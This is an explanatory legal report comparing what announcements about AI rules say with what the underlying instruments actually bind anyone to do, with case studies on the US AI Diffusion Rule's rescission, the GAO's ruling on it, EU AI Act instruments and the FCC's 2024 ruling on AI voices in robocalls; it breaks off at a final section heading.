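# How announcements about AI rules differ from their binding legal effect

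## What makes an AI rule binding

Governments announce AI rules in press releases, fact sheets and speeches, but the legal duties come from other documents, which often do not match the announcements. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal (FCC, 2024), but its ruling still allowed such calls to people who had agreed in advance to receive them.

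In this report, an announcement is any press release, fact sheet, speech or headline that informs the public about a rule. The instrument is the document that determines the rule's legal effect, whether a statute, an order or a pledge. An instrument is binding when it creates a duty that a court or an authority can enforce against someone, though some instruments bind only the government's own staff. The gap is the difference between how an announcement describes a rule and what the instrument does.

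The table lists the main instruments in the United States and the European Union, ordered roughly from strongest to weakest for each. Executive orders fit this ranking poorly because a president addresses them to the government, not the public.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US statute | Congress | Everyone it covers | Courts, in cases that agencies, states or (where Congress allows) private people bring |
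| US legislative rule | An agency, using power from Congress | Everyone it covers, and the agency | The agency and the courts |
| US declaratory ruling | An agency | Nobody beyond what the statute already requires | The agency; courts, if they agree with its reading |
| US guidance | An agency, often its staff | At most the agency's own staff | Agency managers |
| US executive order | The president | The executive branch | The president |
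| US voluntary commitment | A company | Nobody, by law | Nobody directly |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council | Everyone it covers, in every member state | National authorities, the European Commission and the courts |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, using power from a regulation | Everyone it covers | The same bodies |
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Nobody outside the Commission | Nobody directly |
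| EU code of practice | Companies and experts, with the Commission's help | Nobody, by law | The Commission checks whether signatories keep to it |

### Statutes, rules and rulings in the United States

The law professor Peter Strauss, in *Domesticating Guidance* (2019), describes law as layers of documents, each of which settles some questions and leaves finer ones to the layer below. Congress writes a statute in general terms and may have an agency fill in the details through a legislative rule. According to *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the agency must normally publish its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, let the public comment, and then publish the final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can challenge the rule in court as soon as it takes effect. All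 this takes time, which is one reason agencies look for quicker instruments.

In a declaratory ruling, an agency states how it reads an existing law without writing a new regulation. The FCC's robocall decision was a declaratory ruling. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the Commission decided that this phrase covers voices made with AI.

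A judge may disagree with such a ruling's reading of the statute. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* by 6 votes to 3. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Says District Courts Are Not Bound by FCC Orders* (2025) reports that, in private lawsuits under the TCPA, trial courts must interpret the statute themselves and give the FCC's view only "appropriate respect". A company sued over an AI-voiced call can therefore argue that the 1991 statute does not cover the call, whatever the FCC has ruled.

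### Why courts no longer defer to an agency's reading

For forty years judges had often presumed the opposite. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case about the Clean Air Act, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the disputed question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even one the judge would not have reached independently.

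On 28 June 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled *Chevron*, which had required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Fishing companies had objected to a federal rule that made certain vessels carry observers at the owners' expense. Two appeals courts found the fisheries statute ambiguous about who should pay, deferred to the agency and upheld the rule. The Supreme Court sent both cases back.

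The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and assigns "all relevant questions of law" to the reviewing court. Under Chevron, courts presumed that when Congress leaves a term ambiguous, it wants the agency to settle it. The majority called this a fiction because many ambiguities are accidental and resolving them is what judges do. The government argued that agencies know their subject, but the majority answered that a court can learn from an agency without letting it decide. The government also argued that deference keeps the law uniform across the country, but the majority saw no reason to think Congress would prefer a uniform answer to a correct one. In response to the argument that choosing between two plausible readings is often a policy choice, the majority denied that interpretation becomes policymaking just because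 an agency is available to do it. Three justices dissented, one of them in only one of the two cases.

Courts may still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it consistently since. Older decisions that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron still stand. Most importantly, Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term, and courts then review only whether the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly.

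When an agency announces that a decades-old law "covers" AI, its decision may well settle the question if Congress gave it the power to decide. Otherwise, the announcement is a prediction of how judges will rule. The prediction may be a good one, but it doesn't itself create a legal duty.

### Guidance that binds in practice

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law (an interpretive rule) or how it plans to use its discretion (a policy statement). Agencies issue a great deal of it. When Strauss compared shelf space in 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations took up two inches and its technical guidance well over forty feet.

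Agencies can issue guidance without inviting public comment because guidance creates no legal duty by itself. A company that ignores guidance breaks the law only if it also violates the underlying statute or regulation, and it may comply with that law in another way. The agency may still cite published guidance against the company as a kind of precedent, which the company can challenge.

Agency guidance is not formally binding, but a company that needs a permit or fears an inspection may follow it to the letter. The law professor Nicholas Parrillo has studied this pressure through interviews. Courts and scholars call such guidance "practically binding", and some argue that it is a legislative rule issued without the required procedure. Robert Anthony made the broadest version of this argument. He argued that if staff will treat a policy statement as constraining them, or if it strongly influences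 private conduct, the agency should have taken public comments first.

Courts have not drawn a clear line between binding and non-binding documents. The Congressional Research Service describes two decisions of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many disputes with federal agencies, about documents from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In one document, the EPA told its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits. The court declined to review it because state permitting authorities could ignore the recommendations and the EPA could not base an enforcement action on them. The other document, on monitoring air pollution, included a standard statement that it was non-binding. The court reviewed it anyway because it required state authorities to fix weak monitoring rules through the permits that companies had to obtain.

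Strauss thinks "practically binding" mixes up whether a document binds the government with whether it binds the company. A legislative rule binds both. Guidance that staff must follow, but that lets a company show compliance another way, binds only the government. Strauss approves of such guidance because a company that follows it can trust inspectors not to accuse it later, and inspectors in different offices will act alike. The Supreme Court gave that trust some protection in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), holding that an agency had to properly explain why it was abandoning a position from a 1978 opinion letter that employers had come to rely on.

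Guidance works badly when a company feels obliged to comply while the agency stays free to change its mind. Strauss argues that the courts' test encourages this, because agencies that fear a lawsuit attach disclaimers, like one the EPA used, reserving the right to depart from their own guidance or change it without notice. Strauss would instead let people challenge the content of guidance in court, and would call an agency's conduct unlawful when it treats the guidance itself as the source of the duty it is enforcing.

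Strauss concedes that the D.C. Circuit and many scholars would not accept this, but the dispute is mostly about what procedure an agency owes the public. Both camps agree that an agency may not punish a company simply for departing from a policy statement. Strauss's two questions are more useful than the courts' label for understanding an AI announcement, because answering them requires identifying who is under the duty.

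### Orders and promises

An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch. In 2019, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to put their guidance in public databases, withdraw outdated guidance, and take comments before issuing significant new documents. The order had no direct effect on private companies. Agencies had to act on it, and several, including the Department of Labor and the EPA, wrote internal rules to do so. President Biden revoked the order on 20 January 2021 and told agencies to undo the measures they had based on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of those rules had gone through public comment, so an agency might need another round to repeal them. The order lasted less than two years, but the work agencies had done under their own powers survived it for a while.

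A voluntary commitment, the least binding kind of AI rule, is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. No authority can penalise a company merely for breaking one, though a promise that misleads customers may breach general laws against deception.

### The European instruments

In the European Union, a treaty sets part of the ranking. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so it takes effect without national parliaments having to pass anything. Recommendations and opinions have no binding force. The AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, and so is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments signed in July 2026 by the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

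A regulation can let the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend its less essential parts through a delegated act. This is the closest European equivalent to the American legislative rule, but the EU's legislators keep a veto. The amended AI Act, on EUR-Lex, gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act. Either body can extend that period by three months or withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

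National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office handles general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since the 2026 amendments it also has sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies it investigates can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding by decision, and breaking a binding commitment brings fines. A "commitment" can therefore be an enforceable duty in Brussels, although in Washington the word can mean a promise with no legal force.

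Commission guidelines are the European version of guidance. The European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes its February 2025 document on what counts as an AI system as "not binding". Shrishak's *EU's AI Act* (2025) points out that national regulators should consider such guidelines but may interpret the law differently. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Even so, there is strong pressure to comply. When the Commission published non-binding draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties, Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) advised companies to review how they classify their AI uses. The Act adds to that pressure by requiring member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they put their rules on penalties into effect.

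A code of practice is less formal but may have a stronger effect. Under *Article 56* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office invites the makers of general-purpose models to draft the code, with support from academics, civil society groups and others. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the statutory duties. It may also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying a regulation, which gives the code "general validity" across the EU.

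Signing the 2025 code for general-purpose models is optional, and a company can withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission says it will concentrate on whether they keep to the code. On Strauss's grid this looks like an attempt at the good combination, in which a company that follows the document knows what the authority will check. However, a FAQ page is weak assurance, and the legal duty comes from the Act whether or not a company signs.

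### Four kinds of gap

An announcement can depart from its instrument in four ways.

- Scope is what the rule covers. The FCC's headline took in every AI voice in a robocall, and the ruling left out calls made with prior consent.
- Force is whether the document binds anyone. A reader could take the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the obligations of general-purpose model providers for the source of those obligations, which in fact come from the Act.
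- Timing is when the duties apply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for others.
- Penalty is what follows a breach. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, apply to prohibited practices, while the ceiling for most other duties is €15 million or 3%, according to a summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

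An announcement can also make the law sound much weaker than it is. Someone who hears only that the general-purpose AI code is "voluntary" may wrongly conclude that a company can decline it and carry on as before.

A gap can also begin with reporters or lawyers. A reporter who works from a press release may drop its one qualifying clause, and lawyers do the same in notes to clients. The law firm Steptoe headed its note on the robocall ruling *FCC Bans Robocalls Using AI Generated Voices*, then quoted the consent rule in the text below. McDermott Will & Emery, another firm, wrote of a ruling "banning" the calls and gave the exception a sentence later. Both repeated the breadth of the FCC's own headline, so most of the responsibility there lies with the agency. In a third note, on the legal news site JD Supra, a law firm told clients that the ruling did not go as far as the headline.

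## How to check what an announcement binds anyone to do

A reader can work out what an announcement binds anyone to do by asking seven questions. They are best asked in order, because each answer usually shows where to look for the next.

| Question | Where to look | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the instrument? | The link or citation in the announcement, then the Federal Register (US) or EUR-Lex (EU) | Treating the press release as the rule |
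| 2. What legal power does it rest on? | The authority citation at the head of a US regulation, or the opening lines of an EU act | Assuming that power over a subject covers every way of acting on it |
| 3. Whom does it address? | The provisions on scope, and the definitions | Reading an order to officials as an order to companies |
| 4. What does it require, and from when? | The operative text, and the "Dates" paragraph of a Federal Register document or the last article of an EU act | Confusing the day a rule takes effect with the day people must comply |
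| 5. What is the penalty, and who can impose it? | The statute, more often than the rule | Forgetting that others besides the announcing agency may be able to sue |
| 6. Must courts follow it, and can anyone challenge it? | The statute's provisions on court review, court rulings, and decisions of Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Asking only about courts, when Congress may also have a say |
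| 7. Does it still stand? | The online Code of Federal Regulations (US) or the consolidated text on EUR-Lex | Relying on an announcement of repeal |

The US Commerce Department's May 2025 press release on the AI Diffusion Rule is a good practice case. Its headline was about a repeal, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

### The rule behind the headline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule revised controls on advanced chips and added a control on the model weights of certain advanced closed models (BIS, 2025). Model weights are the numbers that determine how an AI model responds. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. Exporters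 would need no licence for the top tier, and could expect approval for the middle tier and refusal for the bottom tier, which included China.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department issued a press release headed "Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule". The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said its enforcement officials had instructions not to enforce it.

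Anyone who searched the Federal Register for the legal document behind this headline would have found the Diffusion Rule but no repeal of it. Under federal law, only the official edition of the Register gives the public legal notice of a regulation, so the lack of a published repeal was a strong sign that the rule still stood.

The wording of the press release was another clue. GAO later compared its two versions in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). On the web page, Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission. In the linked PDF, dated a day earlier, it wrote that it had "initiated" one. "Initiated" was accurate. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the repeal process, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of regulations in force, until the process was complete.

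In an update to its client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster correctly wrote that BIS had "initiated" a rescission and would formalise it later in the Federal Register. Kharon (2025), which sells data on trade and sanctions risks, wrote that BIS had "scrapped" the rule. That was an overstatement, but an easy one to make given Commerce's own headline.

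The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports and directs the president to do so mainly through Commerce, which may list controlled items and require licences for them. This gave Commerce clear authority to make the Diffusion Rule and to repeal it, but not to repeal it by press release. An agency normally has to undo a regulation with another regulation, and Commerce accepted this when it promised to publish one.

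Commerce based the instruction to its staff on a different power, its discretion over which violations to pursue. An agency that uses this discretion to set aside a whole rule has adopted a non-enforcement policy, meaning it stops applying the rule without repealing it.

### Who had to do what, and from when

The Diffusion Rule addressed companies and covered anyone who exported the listed chips or model weights, re-exported them from one foreign country to another, or transferred them within a foreign country. Commerce's instruction addressed its own enforcement staff. Under Strauss's two questions about guidance, the instruction bound the government's employees at most, and companies' legal duties stayed the same on paper.

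The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, two days after the press release, and with certain provisions until 15 January 2026. A reader who checked only the effective date would have thought that exporters had been applying for the new licences for four months.

The word "interim" can cause a similar mistake. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", a rule that an agency puts into force before it considers public comments. Such a rule binds people like any other regulation, even though the agency may still revise it.

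It was harder to tell how much of the law Commerce had stopped enforcing. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applied wherever the company received the chips, so suppliers also needed a licence to send them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

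The Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that companies' questions on this point prompted Commerce to issue guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release. In that guidance, BIS (2026) traced the requirement to 2023 and confirmed that it still applied. According to another firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), the non-enforcement policy covered only controls based on where the chips were going, and only when no company from Macau or an embargoed country was involved.

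Commerce was enforcing or ignoring the same paragraph of the regulations depending on the buyer. A reader could not have worked this out from the press release or the text of the regulations. When an agency announces that it will not enforce a named rule, a reader should check what that rule replaced or absorbed, because it may now contain older duties.

The 2018 Act allows civil fines of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. People who break the rules wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. GAO notes that Commerce has exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the rules. No competitor or customer could sue in its place, so the non-enforcement policy gave companies strong protection. The TCPA, the robocall statute, lets private people sue, so a similar promise from the FCC would protect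 callers much less.

Even so, Commerce could have withdrawn the policy at any time, and a company that shipped chips without a licence the rule required was still breaking a regulation in force. If the government later tried to punish it, the company could argue that the government had publicly told exporters it would not enforce the rule, but that defence might not always succeed. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, as they are under a non-enforcement policy.

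### Whether a court would hear a challenge

A court will usually review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the action is final. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a final action must complete the agency's decision-making process and must determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. In that case, ranchers and irrigation districts objected to a federal wildlife agency's opinion about a water project. The Court treated the opinion as final because it completed the agency's decision-making and changed what the project's operators could lawfully do.

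The D.C. Circuit applied the test in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). Federal Trade Commission staff had concluded in a letter that the Commission's robocall rules covered telemarketers who play recorded clips during live conversations. The industry sued, and the court dismissed the case because the letter was the staff's view and the commissioners could still decide otherwise. Whether a document is binding can therefore depend on who signed it as well as what it contains.

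Commerce's planned repeal would clearly fail this test, because Commerce had not yet repealed anything. The result for the non-enforcement policy is less clear. Commerce had decided how to handle enforcement, but a judge might find that the policy did not determine anyone's rights while the rule remained in force. The question would probably never arise in an ordinary lawsuit, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review.

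### Why GAO called the press release a rule

Congress can overturn agency rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to both houses and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to pass a resolution of disapproval. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force. Because the president can veto the resolution, the procedure works best against rules issued under a previous administration.

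Agencies often dispute that a document is a "rule", and members of Congress ask GAO for an opinion. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for one about the press release in November 2025. GAO asked Commerce for its view and published decision B-337935 on 12 May 2026.

GAO treated the two parts of the press release separately. It found that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, but that the planned repeal was not yet a final action that Congress could review, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps towards it.

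To reach that conclusion, GAO first had to apply the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a rule, which the Congressional Review Act incorporates.

- The definition requires an agency statement. Commerce is an agency, and although the 2018 Act gives export powers to the president, GAO found that Commerce had used its own statutory authority and was not just passing on a presidential decision.
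- The statement must have general or particular applicability and future effect. The policy applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, and it concerned how Commerce would act from then on.
- It must implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or describe an agency's organisation, procedure or practice. GAO found that the press release did both, because Commerce had changed its policy and had told its staff how to carry out the change.

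The definition is broad, and few public statements of policy would fall outside it.

Commerce mainly objected that it had taken no final action. It argued that the press release was an early step towards a new regulation and that the courts' finality test, as applied in *Soundboard*, should decide the matter. It added that it was merely informing the public through the non-enforcement policy how it meant to use its discretion.

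GAO refused to apply the courts' test. That test decides when a private party may sue an agency, whereas the Congressional Review Act (CRA) concerns Congress's oversight of agencies. GAO had taken this position since 2017, calling the case law on when a party may sue "inapposite for CRA purposes".

But GAO still had to decide whether the policy was final or only a draft, so it looked to two of its own 2024 decisions. In one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, published draft guidance and asked for comments. GAO held that the draft was not a rule because the agency planned to revise it and it changed nobody's obligations. In the other, Commerce argued that a notice inviting applications for funding was not final until the department had judged the applications. GAO disagreed because the notice already fixed how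 Commerce would judge them.

GAO thought the non-enforcement policy was much more like the funding notice. Commerce had not asked for comments on the policy or identified any process in which it was a preliminary step, and its officials already had their instructions. GAO therefore called the policy a final determination about enforcement, even though the repeal was unfinished.

This reasoning is close to the first half of the courts' *Bennett* test, so the refusal to use that test mattered mainly for the second half, which concerns rights and obligations. GAO considered those under the exceptions to the Act.

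The Congressional Review Act excludes three kinds of rule. GAO quickly ruled out two, because the policy was not about a particular company and was not an internal matter of management or personnel. The third exception covers rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO agreed that an instruction to enforcement staff was a rule of agency procedure, so the dispute was over its effect on outsiders.

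Commerce cited two earlier GAO decisions in its favour. One concerned a Justice Department memorandum that told prosecutors to charge everyone who crossed the border illegally. The other concerned the end of a programme under which migrants waited in Mexico for their hearings. GAO had applied the exception in both because immigration statutes still determined people's rights, whatever officials did. GAO added a third example, from 2024, in which the Education Department suspended the penalties for missed student loan payments for twelve months. Borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accruing, and the penalties would return.

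GAO found the Diffusion Rule case different because Commerce had set aside every requirement of the rule for everyone it covered. The closest precedent was from January 2026, when the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, used a press statement to drop a requirement to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had found that this changed the credit unions' obligations. GAO also quoted Commerce's own reply to it, which said the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". That is hard to reconcile with a claim that outsiders were barely affected.

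Commerce had a reasonable point, because the text of the Diffusion Rule had not changed, just as the immigration statutes had not, and GAO itself wrote that the rule remained in effect. Commerce and GAO disagreed about whether to look at what the text requires or at what companies actually have to do. GAO's approach suits the purpose of the Congressional Review Act, because if only the text counted, an agency could avoid Congress's scrutiny by ignoring a rule indefinitely instead of repealing it.

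The word "rule" in GAO's decision could mislead readers, though. GAO decided that Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress before the policy took effect, not that the press release had repealed the Diffusion Rule or freed companies from it. GAO's opinion also does not bind Commerce, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing determinations or omissions under the Act.

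### What happened next, and whether the rule still stands

Senator Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May 2026. In July, she used a statutory power to demand information from the administration about its enforcement of chip controls on China, according to *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), a press release from the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats. Nobody in Congress appears to have introduced a resolution to disapprove the non-enforcement policy itself.

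Congress had responded differently when Commerce used the formal route. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended for one year a different export rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It published the suspension in the Federal Register as a "Final rule; stay", with an end date, and submitted it to Congress. In March 2026, Warren and six other senators introduced *S. J. Res. 112* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to disapprove the suspension, and the resolution reached the Senate's calendar, according to the vote-tracking site wtfvote.us (*A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval*, 2026). The agency's other suspension that year had no citation, no end date and no opening for Congress to object.

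Commerce repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule. That rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), "formally rescinds" the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule and states that BIS never enforced them. It also describes the repeal as formalising the rescission that BIS had "announced" in May 2025. "Announced" was the looser of the two words in the original press release, and ten months before the repeal Commerce had told GAO that it had only started the rescission process.

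Commerce did not ask for comments before acting. It cited the 2018 Act as its authority for skipping that step, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The repeal took effect on publication, which suggests that Commerce could have done the same in May 2025.

In its press release on the new rule, dated 15 November, BIS (2026) described measures to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in other countries, but did not mention the repeal. Someone following only Commerce's press releases would have learned of the repeal eighteen months before it happened, but would not have learned when it took place.

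Summaries of the new rule also need checking. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, told readers that BIS had rescinded the "entire" AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is more careful. BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers and the control on model weights, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision covering foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

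The new rule also added duties. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed places have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

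That last requirement also shows the risk of relying on an agency's informal position. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power remotely. The new rule narrows that position considerably. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also makes contestable claims in the rule about the legal status of companies' existing data centre arrangements. A company that relied on the Diffusion Rule not being enforced could have faced a similar reversal if Commerce had changed its mind before the repeal.

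As of December 2026, most of the Diffusion Rule is no longer in the regulations, and its replacement is in force. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

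## The FCC's announcement that AI voices in robocalls are illegal

On 8 February 2024, the FCC published a news release headed "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". It also published the declaratory ruling behind the announcement, FCC 24-17, which the commissioners had adopted unanimously six days earlier.

In the short ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC's commissioners "confirm" that the TCPA's limits on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. A caller who uses such a voice therefore needs the recipient's prior express consent, unless the call has an emergency purpose or is exempt. FCC regulations require written consent if the call advertises or sells something, which the ruling mentions only in a footnote. The ruling did not amend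 any regulation or create a new offence.

### Where the release and the ruling part

The word "makes" in the headline suggests that AI voices in robocalls became illegal on 8 February, but the commissioners' position was that the TCPA, a 1991 statute, already covered them. In the body of the release, the FCC went further and wrote that the ruling made the voice cloning technology used in common scams illegal, although the TCPA restricts calls and doesn't regulate voice cloning itself.

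In a statement attached to the ruling, Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, wrote that calls simulating a human voice are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". Including that condition would have corrected the release, which the FCC issued the same day. The release instead says, well below the headline, that telemarketers, who must obtain written consent before robocalling, must now meet "those same standards" when they use AI voices. A careful reader could infer that AI calls with consent are lawful, but the release doesn't explain how the rule applies to callers that aren't telemarketers, such as pharmacies, schools and campaigns.

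A week before the ruling was published, Rosenworcel announced a proposal to "make AI voice-generated robocalls illegal", according to the law firm Cooley in *FCC* (2024). Cooley itself, however, told clients that the Commission had acted "to confirm" how the statute applied. The press mostly followed the headline. In *FCC bans AI-generated robocalls*, a story for the Associated Press, Swenson (2024) reported that the FCC had "outlawed" robocalls containing AI voices, which is a fair paraphrase of what the agency had told reporters.

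### The notice at the foot of the release

The release ends with the notice "This is an unofficial announcement of Commission action." The FCC adds that official action occurs when it releases the full text of an order, citing *MCI v. FCC*, a 1974 D.C. Circuit decision.

This notice identifies which document counts legally, but it doesn't warn that the two may differ or make an inaccurate headline accurate. Its main legal use concerns deadlines. Anyone who wants an appeals court to overturn an FCC order has 60 days from the order's entry to ask, so it matters whether that period starts with the press release or with the order. In this case the FCC released both on the same day, so the deadline was the same either way.

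On its web page for the release, the FCC describes the ruling more accurately just below the headline. It says the Commission had adopted a ruling recognising that calls made with AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. That is correct, but it leaves out the legal consequences of a call being "artificial".

### What the ruling covers and what it leaves open

The commissioners called a cloned voice artificial because "a person is not speaking" the message. By that reasoning, the ruling doesn't cover a call in which a human reads a script written by a chatbot. A human who talks live while software changes the accent or pitch is a harder case, since a person is speaking but the listener hears a generated sound. The commissioners did not address that case.

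They did address AI agents that hold a conversation. The TCPA, they wrote, allows no exception for technology that claims to be the equivalent of a live agent. For this they relied on their own 2020 ruling about soundboards, the systems with which a telemarketer plays recorded clips during a call. In that ruling the FCC had decided that a live person choosing the clips does not stop the call from using a prerecorded voice. (The Federal Trade Commission staff letter about soundboards, which the D.C. Circuit declined to review, arose under separate telemarketing rules.)

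The ruling covers only outbound calls, so it does not protect someone who calls a bank and reaches an AI assistant. It is also not mainly about text messages, since an ordinary text contains no voice. McDermott Will & Emery nevertheless told clients that the Commission had banned "robocalls and robotexts" with cloned voices. The firm's wording had some basis, because the docket's title mentions robotexts and one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, wrote in a separate statement of voice cloning in "telephone calls and texts".

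The widest exception for AI voices is the FCC's 1992 exemption for noncommercial calls to home landlines. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions: no more than three calls from the same caller in any 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list that the caller keeps. A political campaign that met them could legally call a voter's landline with an AI voice, without asking first, on the day the FCC announced that it had made such voices illegal, and it still can. Elias Law Group, which advises Democratic campaigns, told political clients that they could keep using AI robocalls for some types of call if they followed the rules.

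Callers don't have to disclose that a voice is synthetic. Existing regulations require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying the business or person responsible for it, and a telemarketing message must also offer a way to stop further calls. The FCC applied both requirements to AI voices and added no others.

### What the statute covered already

In November 2023, three months before the ruling, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls. It stated there that its TCPA authority extended to current uses of AI in robocalling and that voice cloning appeared to fall within the existing prohibition. The February ruling confirmed that it did.

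The fake Biden message that prompted the headline, which reached New Hampshire voters in January 2024, was a recording, and the TCPA already restricted prerecorded voices whether a person or a machine produced them. According to Cooley, the FCC had sent a cease-and-desist letter to the company that originated the calls before it issued the ruling. Most mass scams with cloned voices probably also use recordings, since playing a file is cheaper than running a conversation. The FCC's reading of "artificial" matters most for calls in which software generates speech during the call.

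The FCC issued the ruling partly because people asked for it. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged the agency to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, made the same request, arguing that the statute's plain language already covered these calls and asking the FCC to confirm this in writing. No commenter opposed the conclusion. The ruling was an uncontested reading of an old law, a more modest step than the FCC's headline suggested.

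The modesty shouldn't be overdone, though. Different people got different things from the ruling.

Before the FCC's ruling in February 2024, a company selling AI phone agents could tell customers that its product was more like a live employee than a recording, and the customers might honestly have believed it. Since the ruling, it has been much harder for callers to claim they believed this. Courts can triple damages under the TCPA when a caller broke the law "willfully or knowingly", so the ruling can increase the damages a caller owes without having created any new duty.

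In its release, the FCC promised state attorneys general "new tools". It said they could previously pursue only the outcome of an AI call, such as fraud, and could now also pursue the use of the AI voice. This is hard to reconcile with the ruling. If the statute already covered AI voices, the attorneys general could already sue over them, because the TCPA lets states bring cases over a pattern of illegal calls. Further down, the FCC made the more defensible claim that states have their own enforcement tools, which "may be tied to robocall definitions under the ...". A state law that borrows the federal definition would cover AI voices more securely once the FCC had published its interpretation. Starks described the benefit as "certainty of authority", which is about right for 2024, when most trial courts treated the FCC's interpretations as binding.

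Private plaintiffs got the same certainty, because they could cite the ruling in a lawsuit over an AI call and expect the judge to accept it. The Supreme Court has since removed most of that advantage.

### Ten thousand calls

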